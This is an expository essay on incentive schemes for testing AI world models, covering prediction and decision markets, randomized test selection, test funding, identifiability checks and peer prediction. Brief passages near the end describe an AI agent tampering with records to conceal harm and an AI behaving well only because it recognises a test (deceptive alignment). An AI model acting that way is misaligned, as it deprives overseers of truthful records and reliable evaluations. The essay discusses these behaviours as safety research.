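Replication projects provide the best data on how well people can forecast specific experiments. A team repeats a published study, usually with a larger sample and a plan fixed beforehand, and counts it as replicated if the effect is statistically significant in the original direction. Before the results arrive, researchers trade contracts that pay out only if the study replicates, so the price can be read as the probability of replication.

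In the first large test, which Anna Dreber and colleagues published in 2015, prediction markets were right 71% of the time about whether 41 psychology studies would replicate. A survey of the same traders was right 58% of the time. In a 2018 project on 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, the average market price implied that 63% would replicate, and 62% did. In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled four such projects, covering 103 findings, of which roughly half replicated. The markets were right 73% of the time. Their prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, compared with 0.56 for simple survey averages.

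Scientists therefore know a fair amount about which published results will fail, and will say so when asked. The markets are wrong about a quarter of the time, which is a reason to run the experiment rather than rely on the market price. The small gap between markets and surveys suggests that more of the benefit comes from asking a precise question than from the money.

A failed replication raises Duhem's problem again. The original researchers often reply that the new participants came from a different culture, or that the new team changed some detail of the procedure. Organisers of several projects tried to prevent this by asking the original researchers to review the plan before data collection. When researchers still complained afterwards, their complaints might have justified another experiment, but the traders had already been paid.

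## Who chooses the experiments and who pays for them

A laboratory that can run one test a week will soon have more proposals than it can handle, especially if AI systems write them. It needs a way to choose which tests to run and a source of money to pay for them. Who chooses and who pays also affects which flaws critics look for, since few critics will work on a proposal that is unlikely to be tested.

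### Four ways to choose

The critic knows most about the suspected flaw, so there is good reason to let it choose the test. But if it is paid for winning, it will choose the test it is most likely to win, which may be one that tends to go wrong in its favour. For example, the test might need a delicate catalyst sample that laboratories often spoil.

The model's author has the opposite interest and knows under which conditions the model is accurate. In the reactor example, an author who wanted to avoid exposing a flaw would suggest measuring the catalyst after one hour, when the two accounts differ by only one standard error. Authors also know their model's weak points better than anyone else, so the principal should ask them to suggest experiments but not let them choose which ones to run.

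The principal relies on the model, so it has the strongest reason to want dangerous flaws found. Its main handicap is ignorance, so it will favour tests of mechanisms it already finds plausible and will need advice from the critics and the author about the rest. If it is under pressure to start up the plant, it may prefer tests that are quick and unlikely to reveal flaws.

Nobody can steer a lottery if the draw is public. But a lottery that treats all proposals equally ignores merit. If two out of 50 proposals concern serious flaws, a single draw has only a 4% chance of picking one of them. Critics can also improve their odds by submitting more proposals.

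The principal could collect forecasts about every proposed test and then run the most promising one. Economists call this a decision market, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999, but in its simplest form it gives forecasters a reason to lie.

### Two developers and a dishonest expert

In a decision market, people bet on what would happen under each of several options, and the decision maker uses the forecasts to choose one. Only the chosen option produces a result, so the organisers cancel the bets on the others.

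In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire one of two developers and wants the project finished on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the correct figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert reports this honestly, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because the forecast for B was already right. If the expert instead corrects A's forecast but lowers B's below 70%, the manager hires A and pays the expert for the correction. The lie about B costs the expert nothing, because nobody will ever find out how B would have done.

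The same thing can happen with tests. Suppose the principal can test either the catalyst or the cooling system this week and will choose the test more likely to expose a flaw. The market forecast is 80% for the catalyst and 60% for the cooling system. A critic who agrees about the catalyst, but has private reasons to put the cooling system at 70%, profits by understating the chance that the catalyst test will expose a flaw. The laboratory then tests the cooling system instead, and no result corrects the false forecast about the catalyst.

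A lie can also do harm when the expert's private knowledge is bad news. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an example in which a market forecasts a two-thirds chance that an investment in solar energy will make a profit, and a two-fifths chance for one in wind. An expert knows that the chance for solar is only one-third. If the expert reports only that, the money goes to wind, and the expert earns nothing because they have no correction to make to the wind forecast. If the expert also falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the money stays in solar, the worse investment, and the expert is paid for lowering the solar forecast.

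### Giving every test a chance

Chen and colleagues restore honest incentives by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the forecaster's score by that chance. Let d_a be the chance that the principal runs test a, P_a the forecast for that test, o its result and s a proper scoring rule. If the laboratory runs test a, the forecaster receives s(P_a, o)/d_a. Writing E for an average over the forecaster's own beliefs, its expected payment is

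Σ d_a · E[s(P_a, o)/d_a] = Σ E[s(P_a, o)],

where both sums run over all the tests. The chances cancel, so the forecaster cannot gain by changing them, and each remaining term is highest when the forecaster reports what it believes about that test.

To see how this removes the temptation, suppose the principal runs the favourite test 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. It scores forecasts with the quadratic rule, which is based on squared errors, scaled so that one unit is 1,000 points. The critic then expects to gain 20 points for correcting the cooling forecast from 60% to 70%, whichever test is the favourite. To make the cooling test the favourite, the critic would have to lower the catalyst forecast to, say, 65%, and would lose 45 points on average. The laboratory would then test the catalyst only one time in ten, but the critic's loss would be multiplied by ten when it did.

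The 2014 article compares the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students can guess which question it will be, they neglect the others. If the assistant might mark any question, and gives more weight to those less likely to be chosen, each student's expected grade is the same as if every question were marked.

Chen and colleagues also prove that the randomness is unavoidable. Their full-support theorem shows that a payment rule can make honesty the single best policy for every forecaster only if the decision rule has "full support", meaning that it gives every option a chance above zero, whatever the forecasts are. If one test has no chance of taking place, two forecasters who disagree only about that test expect the same payment from any given report. The same report is therefore best for both, and it cannot be the honest report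 of both.

The drawback is that the payments can become very large. A score of 100 on a test with a 2% chance of being run becomes 100/0.02 = 5,000, and at a 0.1% chance it becomes 100,000. The most that the principal could lose grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. The average payment is still 100, because the 5,000 is paid only 2% of the time, but the principal must have the 5,000 available. The forecaster's possible losses grow in the same proportion, so it needs a much larger deposit.

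A principal with a fixed budget can use the largest payment it can afford to work out the minimum chance each test must have of being run. If the highest unscaled score is 100 and the budget is 5,000, every test needs at least a 2% chance. With ten proposed tests, these minimum chances add up to 20%. The principal can give the remaining 80% to its favourite, which then has an 82% chance of being run. With more than 50 tests, the minimum chances add up to more than 100%, so no lottery fits the budget. An AI critic could write 50 proposals in an afternoon, so somebody would have to screen them first, and the market cannot reward honest forecasts about the tests that the screener rejects. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance mechanism that would pass the risk of a large payment to a third party.

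The same scaling brings back critics who avoid tests that may never be run. In the earlier example with a fixed reward, a critic needed a 0.52 chance of being right when the laboratory had only a 25% chance of running the test. If the principal multiplies both the reward and the deposit by four, the critic needs only a 0.28 chance, the same as for a test that is certain to be run. But the critic must then be able to afford a deposit of 100 instead of 25.

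Chen and colleagues admit that few managers would hire the slower developer because of a random draw. A promise to choose tests at random is easier to believe, because an unlucky draw wastes a week in the laboratory but doesn't commit the principal to a bad decision. An outsider should still conduct the draw, since a principal who disliked the result might be tempted to repeat it. The method doesn't cover tests so dangerous that the principal would refuse to run them even if they were drawn.

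### Forecasters who care about the decision

The proof assumes that forecasters care only about their payments from the market. But a model's author wants the model to succeed, and a competitor may want it to fail. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) show that no payment rule can guarantee honesty when forecasters have a personal interest in the decision. The principal has to balance how much influence it gives their reports, how much it can pay them, and how much manipulation it will tolerate. The quadratic rule minimizes the worst-case manipulation. A principal could therefore let the author's forecasts affect the choice of test only slightly, but it would then make less use of what the author knows.

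The principal could also skip forecasts and ask one expert to recommend a test. In the energy example, the 2014 article suggests giving the expert a percentage of the profit. The expert then shares the company's goal, and the company can follow the advice without a lottery.

Adding a bonus for accurate predictions would spoil this arrangement, because the critic would recommend tests whose results everyone can predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* gives an example in which the best option has several equally likely outcomes and a bad option has only one possible outcome. With ten equally likely outcomes, an expert paid by the quadratic rule expects a score of 0.1 for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the bad one.

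Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that the principal should give or sell the expert shares in its project. If it consults several experts, it should not let any of them sell the shares short, because they could profit from the project's failure. The ban on short selling also makes sense for world models, since a critic who would profit from an accident has a reason to keep quiet about the flaw that could cause it. Shares are harder to define for world models because the benefit of finding a flaw is an accident that doesn't happen. The parties would have to agree in advance on an estimate of what each discovery is worth.

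### Manipulation in the laboratory

In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) tested whether people take advantage of these incentives. They recruited workers online and told them how many of the 100 balls in each of two urns were black. The workers traded on the chance of drawing a black ball from each urn, and the market prices influenced which urn the organisers drew from. On average, manipulation paid about five times as much as honesty, though participants earned only about $2.50 each.

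In the first experiment, each person traded alone with an automated market-maker. The combined pricing error for the two urns rose by almost six percentage points, from a baseline of about 33, when traders could profit from lying, and hardly changed when they could not. If the organisers always chose the urn with the higher price, they chose the wrong one 21.8% of the time. In a comparison group where they drew from both urns, leaving traders nothing to manipulate, the prices favoured the wrong urn 17.4% of the time.

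For a third group, the organisers chose an urn at random, with better odds for the one with the higher price. Traders manipulated prices just as much, and the organisers chose the wrong urn 40.2% of the time, mostly because the draw overruled correct prices. Randomness can therefore lead to many wrong choices, but the result is weak evidence against the theory, because the traders did not know exactly how risky manipulation was under the random rule, and the proof works only if payments are scaled to the chances.

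In the second experiment, people traded in pairs, and the manipulation disappeared. A trader who pushed down the price of the better urn now risked having their partner buy it cheaply and push the price back up. Teschner and colleagues conclude that manipulation is not a serious problem in realistic markets and that the principal should simply follow the prices. A market in tests of a world model might be easier to manipulate than theirs, because only one critic may understand a given mechanism well enough to correct a false price.

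*An Experimental Analysis of Information Aggregation in Decision Markets* (ElKashef, 2023) gives more support to the theory. In groups of four, 96 participants traded on whether each of two urns was mostly red or mostly blue. Each participant saw one ball from one urn, so the group had to combine its information through the market. One version of the experiment opened both urns. Another always opened the urn that was more likely to be mostly red according to the market. The third opened that urn 75% of the time and the other urn 25% of the time, and adjusted the payments to match those chances.

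| Which urn the organisers opened | Average pricing error (percentage points) | Average price of "mostly red" after two blue balls (correct value 6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 19% |
| Always the favourite | 25 | 36% |
| The favourite 75% of the time | 22 | 29% |

Always opening the favourite produced a significantly larger error than opening both urns, while the random rule did not. The overall difference between the favourite rule and the random rule was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that randomness helps in general. The difference was clearest when both balls from an urn were blue. Traders who knew this should have bet that the urn was mostly blue, but the bet would be void if the organisers opened the other urn, and many seem to have avoided it. In a market on tests, a critic who knows that a popular test is a waste of time would have the same reason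 to say nothing.

ElKashef also describes an earlier thesis by Forsell (2016), in which decision markets forecast worse than a prediction market whether or not the decision rule was random. Forsell's traders had to forecast a continuous quantity using five contracts, and this complexity may have hidden any effect of the incentives.

Experiments on traders with outside interests have had conflicting results. According to Teschner and colleagues, Hanson and others found in 2006 that manipulators could not make prices less accurate, but Deck and others found in 2013 that manipulators could fool people watching the market. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that managers underused market prices when manipulators were present, and that suspicion of manipulation led to worse decisions even when there was none. A principal should therefore publish who is trading and what interests they have, or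 it may pay for forecasts that it doesn't trust enough to use.

All of this evidence comes from people playing short games for small sums. AI critics could practise over thousands of rounds and might discover manipulations that human participants missed. They might also learn to be honest if the payments reward honesty. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulated software agents that learned to make forecasts that were useful for decisions when the payments followed the kind of rule Chen and colleagues recommend.

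### What a test is worth

A test is useful to the principal only if the result could change what the principal does. The value of information measures how much money that change would save, so the test most likely to find a flaw is not always the one most worth running.

Suppose the principal thinks there is a 10% chance that a suspected flaw is real. Ignoring a real flaw would cost £2 million, so ignoring the criticism costs £200,000 on average. Redesigning immediately would remove the danger for £50,000. A conclusive test would cost £20,000, with a 10% chance of then needing the redesign, for an average total of £25,000. Testing first therefore saves an average of £25,000 compared with redesigning immediately, the best alternative. If the principal pays a reward only when the test confirms the flaw, which happens one time in ten, it can offer up to £250,000 before the test stops being worthwhile.

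| Chance that the flaw is real | Cheapest choice without a test | Average cost without a test | Average cost with a test | Highest reward worth paying on confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Ignore it | £10,000 | £20,250 | None |
| 2.5% | Either | £50,000 | £21,250 | £1,150,000 |
| 10% | Redesign | £50,000 | £25,000 | £250,000 |
| 40% | Redesign | £50,000 | £40,000 | £25,000 |
| 70% | Redesign | £50,000 | £55,000 | None |

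In this example, testing is worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is between about 1% and 60%. The test is most valuable at 2.5%, where the principal would otherwise be indifferent between ignoring the possible flaw and redesigning the plant. Expected information gain is highest at 50%, but the test saves only £5,000 there because a principal with such serious doubts would redesign the plant anyway. When an accident costs far more than a precaution, the principal should spend most of its testing money on flaws that are unlikely but not negligible.

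These figures depend heavily on the test being conclusive. Suppose it detects 90% of real flaws and gives a false alarm in 5% of cases where there is no flaw. At a 10% chance of a flaw, the principal pays £20,000 for the test and, on average, £6,750 for redesigns and £20,000 for accidents caused by flaws the test missed. The total is £46,750, so the test now saves only £3,250, and the highest reward worth paying for a positive result falls to about £24,000.

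There is also an argument for paying critics more than the table suggests. A principal that had never thought of the flaw was ignoring it, at an average cost of £200,000. The criticism and a conclusive test together reduce this to £25,000, so the critic could argue for a reward of up to £1.75 million if the test confirms the flaw. Most of that value comes from the idea itself, because a principal that has heard the idea could redesign the plant for £50,000 and pay the critic nothing. Critics who foresee this may keep their best ideas to themselves, so the principal has to commit to its rewards before it sees any proposals.

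Within these limits, the right reward depends on what critics spend to find flaws, which the principal usually doesn't know. If a critic spends £5,000 looking for a flaw that has a 10% chance of being real, a £50,000 reward would cover its costs on average, and anything more would be profit. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study a principal that never learns what its experts know or what they spent to find it out. They look for the payment scheme that leaves the principal as close as possible, in the worst case, to what it could have achieved with full knowledge.

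### Who pays for the laboratory

The critic, the losing side, or the principal could pay the £20,000 for the test. The table below gives the chance of winning that a critic would need to break even with a £100,000 reward, ignoring effort and any other deposit.

| Cost of the test | Critic always pays | Loser pays | Principal pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| £2,000 | 2% | 2% | Any |
| £20,000 | 20% | 17% | Any |
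| £200,000 | Impossible | 67% | Any |

Charging critics for experiments keeps out frivolous proposals. It also excludes critics who don't have £20,000, and prevents tests for flaws that are unlikely to be real but would be disastrous if they were. A critic with a 10% chance of being right would not propose the test, even though the principal would gain £25,000 on average from running it. Some critics could find investors, but they would have to explain the flaw first, and the investors might take the idea.

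If the loser pays, a critic who wins gets its money back, and the model's developer bears the cost. Developers would then have a reason to look for flaws before anyone else does, but also to oppose every proposed test, especially an expensive one. Critics would have to put up more money for more expensive tests, so the rule would discourage criticism most where testing is expensive, even if the flaw would be catastrophic. If a failed instrument check voids a test, neither side loses, so the principal would have to pay for it.

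When the principal pays for experiments, critics need no savings or investors. But they will also propose expensive tests freely, so the principal has to ration tests by its own estimate of their value. It would refuse to test a mechanism it considers only 0.5% likely.

A principal can avoid much of this by paying for every test it considers worthwhile and letting critics pay for the ones it refuses. Suppose a critic puts the chance of a flaw at 30% and the principal puts it at 0.5%. The critic pays £20,000 for the test and, if the test finds the flaw, gets the money back plus a £100,000 reward. By its own estimate, the critic gains £16,000 on average. By the principal's estimate, the principal pays out only £600 on average and saves £9,750 by catching the flaw. Each side expects to profit because they disagree about the odds. The critic still has to raise £20,000 up front, so this works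 best for well-funded critics or cheap tests.

### Hanson's audit lottery

Some disputes involve too little money to pay for a test under any of these rules. A small market on a scientific claim may likewise hold too little to pay judges for a careful verdict. Hanson's solution is an audit lottery, in which the organisers gamble the market's money so that it occasionally grows large enough to pay for one.

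In his example, a market holds $10, but a verdict costs $50. A fair gamble would give the market a one in five chance of reaching $50 and otherwise leave it with nothing. Paying the judges would use up the whole $50, so it makes sense to gamble for more. If the market instead took a one in 50 chance of $500, a win would leave $450 for the winning bettors after the judges were paid. The average cost of judging would fall from $10 to $1, because the market would need a verdict only one time in 50.

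A principal could fund expensive tests without a casino by pooling the stakes from small disputes. Suppose there are 100 disputes with £1,000 staked on each, and a test to settle any one of them costs £20,000. The principal draws one dispute at random, spends £20,000 of the £100,000 pool on its test and pays the remaining £80,000 to the winner. Each dispute contributes an average of £200 towards testing. Critics and developers still have a reason to take care over each claim, because the laboratory could test any claim.

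Abramowicz (2021), a legal scholar, makes a similar proposal for compensating people who lose disproportionately from new legislation. A tribunal would carefully examine about 1,000 claims, rather than rush through millions, and divide the entire fund among their holders in proportion to the value it assigned to each claim. Intermediaries would buy claims beforehand and would have reason to pay more for strong ones, so money could also reach people whose claims the tribunal never examined. With so much at stake in each case, lawyers would also have good reason to develop the facts and arguments properly.

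The pooled lottery would put off critics who dislike risk, since 99 of the 100 disputes end with both sides losing their stakes. The principal also wouldn't learn who was right in those 99. That may be acceptable when the worst outcome is a slightly inefficient plant, but a suspected flaw that could cost £2 million should have its own test.

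## Experiments that cannot be run, and the case for acting without them

A principal with enough money, or an audit lottery, can pay for an expensive test. Some tests stay out of reach whatever the budget, for four reasons that the reactor can illustrate:

- The test is too slow. The critic predicts that the catalyst will crumble after five years of use, and the plant opens next month.
- The test is too dangerous or unethical. The critic predicts that the full-sized reactor will explode if a cooling pump fails while staff are on site.
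- Present instruments are too crude. The critic's account and the incumbent model differ by 0.01 in catalyst activity, and the sensor has a standard error of 0.05.
- The difference is non-identifiable. The two accounts predict the same result for every experiment of the permitted kind.

Sometimes money can overcome the limits of a crude instrument, for example by paying for more readings. Averaging 400 readings would reduce the standard error to 0.0025, a quarter of the gap. But averaging reduces only errors that vary between readings, so if a sensor always reads 0.02 too high, the average will also be 0.02 too high. If the difference is non-identifiable, even a perfect sensor would not help, so the principal should check for this before buying a better one.

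### Telling a hard test from an impossible one

*LLM-IDEA* (Shetty and Braga-Neto, 2026) describes a research system that makes this check automatically. Language models propose explanations and experiments, and a program with no language model in it works out what the experiments could reveal.

The program starts with a sensitivity matrix, which has a row for each reading and a column for each unknown number in the model. Each entry is the rate at which the row's reading changes as the column's unknown rises. Suppose the reactor's engineers know neither the reaction speed k nor the catalyst's activity a, which they take to be constant, and can measure only the unreacted feed, which settles at F/(k·a), where F is the feed rate. If k and a are both 1, a reading at a feed rate of 1 gives the row (−1, −1), and one at a feed rate of 2 gives (−2, −2).

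The two columns are identical, so the readings cannot separate k from a. If k rises by a tiny amount and a falls by the same amount, no reading changes. The program reports this combination, written (1, −1), as a null direction.

A null direction shows only that the experiments chosen so far cannot help. To find out whether others of the same kind could, the program leaves the feed rate as the symbol F and calculates how the reading changes along the null direction:

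(−F)(1) + (−F)(−1) = 0.

The answer is zero for every feed rate, so the program issues a certificate that no experiment of this kind will separate k from a. The engineers need a different kind of experiment, such as comparing a sample of the catalyst with a fresh one in the laboratory.

A zero in this calculation does not always mean that the experiments cannot determine a parameter. If a model predicts b³x² and b is 0, a tiny change in b has almost no effect on any reading, yet a single experiment could still determine b. The program therefore repeats the calculation at nearby parameter values and withholds the certificate if the experiments can reveal more there. Shetty and Braga-Neto prove that if the experiments cannot reveal more, a family of parameter values gives identical predictions for every experiment in the class. The proof requires a model written as equations. For a black-box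 simulator, the program can only try many sampled experiments, which gives evidence but not proof.

When research stalls, the program gives one of three verdicts:

- Capability limit: the data are sufficient, and the researcher should keep looking for the right explanation.
- Resolvable within the class: a better experiment of the same kind would settle the question.
- Change the class: no experiment of this kind can settle it.

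A principal could run this check on every proposal before accepting a deposit. If the result is to change the class, the critic has to name a different kind of experiment, which saves the laboratory time. Paying critics for accurate predictions would not help either. All the accounts in the family make the same predictions, so a critic would earn the same amount with any of them.

### Circuits, drugs and invented physics

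Shetty and Braga-Neto ran the program on ODEBench, a collection of 63 systems of differential equations, 62 of which contain constants to estimate. The initial data were enough to identify the constants in 60 of them. One exception was an electrical circuit whose three constants affect its behaviour only through two combinations. The program certified that no starting voltage or length of recording could separate all three. The other exception, a model of a harvested population, needed only one more run from a different starting point.

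The first version of the method wrongly passed the circuit because rounding errors made a true zero look like a small effect. The final run used a corrected method. Most of these textbook systems let the experimenter observe everything, so the 60 successes are weak evidence of how often real disputes are testable.

A drug model gives an example of changing the class of experiments. When a patient swallows a drug, only a fraction of the dose reaches the blood, where it spreads through some volume of the body. Blood samples reveal the ratio of the fraction to the volume, but neither number separately. Sampling four times as often did not help, nor did extending the sampling period from 24 to 72 hours. The program recommended adding an intravenous dose, all of which reaches the blood, and pharmacologists already do this.

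The third set of results concerns DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark in which language models investigate simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. A model has to predict how objects move and explain why, and another language model grades the explanation. In two of the 11 public worlds, the top grade required describing the force with a "fractional operator" instead of a power law, although no experiment the benchmark allows can distinguish the two descriptions. In those worlds, all 15 results with accurate predictions failed on explanation, compared with five of nine in worlds without the problem. However, 11 of the 15 came from a world whose marking guide also misdescribed the simulated force, which may explain some of the failures. In either case, a principal who lets a judge reward explanations could end up paying for particular wording.

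The method examines a model only near one set of parameter values, so it can miss a distant set that fits equally well. In the drug model, swapping the rates of absorption and elimination, and adjusting the absorbed fraction to match, gives exactly the same blood readings after a swallowed dose, and the local check does not detect this. A certificate also depends on which experiments are included in the class. If the class is too narrow, the certificate will wrongly suggest that no experiment can settle the question. Critics are still needed to propose missing mechanisms, because the check can assess a mechanism only after someone writes it into the equations and so gives it a column in the matrix.

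### Whether an invisible flaw matters

When no experiment can separate two accounts, the principal can ignore the difference if both give every outcome in the safety specification the same probability whatever the AI system does. A proof under one account then also holds under the other. Dalrymple and colleagues make a related point when they write that a world model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the specification and the context. The argument works for k and a because the heat in the reactor depends only on their product, so an engineer who divides the product wrongly between the two makes a harmless mistake.

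The argument fails if the AI system can do things that the experimenters could not. Suppose that under one account of a drug, 60% of a swallowed dose reaches a volume of 30 litres, and under another, 100% reaches 50 litres. The ratio of dose to volume is the same, so no test with tablets can distinguish them. If a medical AI system then injects 100 milligrams, the initial concentration is 3.3 milligrams per litre under the first account and 2.0 under the second. If the safety limit is 2.5, the injection is safe only under the second account. The argument therefore holds only if the two accounts agree about the results of everything the system might do in use, which is a much stronger requirement than agreeing about the results of the permitted experiments.

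A specification can also mention things that nobody observes. Dalrymple and colleagues allow harm to depend on how a group of wise people would hypothetically judge an outcome. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, consider an AI agent that tampers with the records so that they show no harm when harm has occurred. An account in which the plant is safe and one in which its alarms have stopped working could fit the same log perfectly, even though the specification is about the difference between them.

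In the worst case, the accounts make the same predictions about everything except the disaster, so the only decisive test is the disaster. This is probably rarer than it sounds, because most physical mechanisms have milder effects first. A catalyst loses activity for hours before a reactor overheats, and the principal should press a critic to find a similar early sign. Some mechanisms may have no early sign. An AI system might behave well only because it can recognise a test, which is a form of what Dalrymple and colleagues call deceptive alignment. Passing more tests would then prove little.

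A payment that depends on whether a disaster happens cannot motivate honest forecasts either. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt and promises to pay for accuracy at the end of the quarter. The adviser would not be paid if the firm went bankrupt, so he does best to report a probability of zero whatever the real risk. Placing the money with an outside party would solve this for a single firm, but not for a global catastrophe, after which the reward might be worthless.

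### Smaller, faster and partial tests

The principal can often run a substitute for the experiment it wants. Every substitute adds the auxiliary assumption that its result will carry over to the real system, and the parties should write that assumption into the settlement rule with the others.

A smaller version can substitute for a dangerous test, but its result may not hold at full size if the mechanism changes with scale, as heat loss in a reactor does. A vessel ten times as wide, with the same shape, holds 1,000 times as much reacting material but has only 100 times as much wall to lose heat through, so a small reactor may stay cool when the full-sized one would not. The critic therefore has strong evidence if the small reactor overheats, while the developer has much weaker evidence if it stays cool, and in that case the critic should not lose its whole deposit.

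Laboratories can sometimes speed up slow tests. If every extra 10 degrees doubles the speed of catalyst decay, running the sample 30 degrees hotter cuts an 80-hour test to 10 hours. The laboratory must then assume that heat only accelerates the ordinary decay. If the higher temperature melts the catalyst's surface, which never happens in the plant, the test will seem to confirm a flaw that doesn't exist.

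Testing one component avoids the risks of running the whole system, as in the ten-hour catalyst test. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a similar method for proofs, in which the verifier divides a system into parts and checks each part along with the "contracts" between them. This approach can miss interactions that nobody wrote down. As they explain, if two backup components each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, they will fail together only once in a million runs. But if one in ten of each component's failures comes from a power cut that disables both, they will fail together about once in 10,000 runs, a hundred times as often, and testing each component separately would not reveal this.

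The principal can also look for a natural experiment, where events have already created the conditions that a laboratory could not. For example, another company may have left its catalyst in place for five years. Such a case is useful only if the reason for the unusual conditions has nothing to do with the result. If companies keep only the catalysts that still work well, the five-year-old ones will make catalysts seem more durable than they usually are. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, mention a similar problem in public health. Death rates may be higher where governments have adopted an effective treatment, because governments adopt it only when many people are dying.

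Even full-scale testing relies on assumptions about the future. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a safety driver needing to intervene. The record suggests a low failure rate, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such vehicles as they get used to them. A substitute test is worth running only if its assumptions are easier to check than the original claim, because otherwise the principal has just replaced a dispute about the claim with one about the assumptions.

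### Requiring safety under both accounts

The best argument for acting without a test is that the principal needs only a system that is safe whether or not the critic is right. The principal can widen the world model to include the critic's account, and the verifier can then look for a proof that the system is safe under both the original account and the critic's.

Human behaviour is too complicated to model exactly, so Dalrymple and colleagues describe a way to represent it using nondeterminism, which in computer science means allowing several possible behaviours without assigning probabilities to them. The world model gives a set of things a person might do, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for every one.

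For the reactor, the widened model could allow any catalyst activity between the critic's exp(−0.05t) and the incumbent model's 1. Suppose the temperature stays within its limit as long as the unreacted feed never exceeds 1.5 times its original level. At the full feed rate, the proof would hold for only about eight hours, because the unreacted feed would then reach that level if the catalyst decayed at the critic's rate. The plant could replace its catalyst every eight hours. It could instead gradually reduce the feed after hour eight, reaching 55% of the normal rate by hour 20 and losing about 15% of its output over the run. The new proof would hold whether the catalyst decays at the critic's rate, more slowly or not at all.

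Restricting the plant's operation deals with omissions better than arguing about their probability. Nobody has to agree on a prior or run an experiment, and the critic's formula doesn't have to be exactly right. The restriction can also be temporary. The plant could run at reduced feed while a slow catalyst test continues elsewhere, then return to full feed if the incumbent model passes.

There is a case for paying the critic something at this stage, because the verifier can check whether the existing safety proof fails under the rival account. A failure would show that the criticism matters if it is true, but not that it is true, so the payment should be small and the main reward should stay on offer in case a test becomes possible. A large payment would again let critics earn money by endlessly listing plausible omissions.

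### When doubts pile up

Widening the model to allow for every critic's claim would eventually leave the AI system with nothing it could safely do. Suppose one critic claims that the reactor overheats whenever the feed rate is above 60% of normal, and another claims that a rate below 70% leaves too little flow to carry away the heat. No feed rate satisfies both, and if the reactor is already running, even shutting it down may be unsafe if one of them is right.

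The principal could leave the model unchanged and lower its confidence in the guarantee. The (1 − ε)ⁿ bound gave only 37% for an ε of 0.001 over 1,000 steps, and reaching 99% would require an ε of about 0.00001. The catalyst either decays or it doesn't, so a structural flaw isn't a fresh risk at every step, and it is more natural to count doubts than steps. But if critics raise 100 independent doubts, each with a 1% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are wrong is still only about 37%.

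The principal has to decide which doubts to act on. When it can't test for a suspected flaw, it can only ignore the doubt or redesign the plant. At the costs given earlier, it should redesign if the chance that the flaw is real is above 2.5%.

Bengio and colleagues propose a more cautious rule. They assume that one of several competing theories is correct, multiply each theory's probability by the chance of harm it predicts, and use the prediction of the theory with the highest product. Averaging the predictions could hide a danger that only one theory predicts, while always using the most alarming prediction would give wild theories too much influence.

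Suppose constant activity has a 95% chance of being right and implies a 0.1% chance of an accident, while catalyst decay has a 5% chance of being right and implies a 50% chance of an accident. Multiplying the two probabilities for each account gives 0.00095 for constant activity and 0.025 for decay. The rule uses the account with the larger product, so it treats the risk as 50%, whereas the ordinary average would be only 2.6%. If decay had a 0.1% chance of being right, its product would fall to 0.0005, and the rule would use the 0.1% estimate from the incumbent model, constant activity. A doubt about the incumbent model therefore affects the decision only when it is plausible and dangerous enough to have the larger product.

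Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent data, the chosen theory's estimate will be at least as high as the true risk, provided the correct theory is on the list with a probability above zero. They give a different bound for data that are not independent samples, but it can exceed 1, in which case it rules nothing out.

The proof also requires every theory to predict a different pattern of observations. Non-identifiable accounts don't meet this condition, so their relative odds stay the same however much data the principal collects. The rule can prevent many doubts from stopping all activity, but for doubts that no experiment can settle, it depends entirely on the probabilities assigned at the start.

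### Paying experts for agreeing, and for more than agreeing

The principal could ask experts for those probabilities, but experts who earn the same whatever they report have little reason to think hard. The principal can't pay them for accuracy either, because the full-support theorem requires every test to have some chance of being run. Lehmann reviews more than 25 schemes that avoid this problem by comparing experts' reports with each other.

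The simplest scheme pays experts when their reports agree. Suppose a criticism has a 10% chance of being right, and two experts study it independently, each reaching the correct verdict 80% of the time. Because flaws are rare, an expert who finds one should expect the other to report it only 38% of the time. That expert will therefore earn more on average by reporting no flaw, and the principal will lose the warnings it most needs.

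Peer prediction removes this incentive by treating each report as a forecast of what the other expert will report. A report of a flaw counts as a 38% forecast that the other expert will also report one. A report of no flaw counts as a 22% forecast that the other expert will report a flaw, which is the correct figure for an expert who found nothing. The principal applies a proper scoring rule to the forecast, so an expert earns the most by reporting honestly if the other expert does too.

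*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Ligett and Schoenebeck, 2016) gives the general conditions under which honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no expert can gain by changing strategy while the others stay honest. The experts must start with the same beliefs, and what each one learns must help predict what the others learn.

Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. In the example, both experts could always report no flaw without reading the criticism. Under a scoring rule based on squared errors, their average penalty would be 0.05, compared with 0.19 if both were honest. Lehmann recounts a 2014 experiment in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly and soon coordinated on false reports that paid better. Workers on a flat fee were more honest. However, the game made collusion unusually easy, and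 it favoured the flat fee because telling the truth took no effort.

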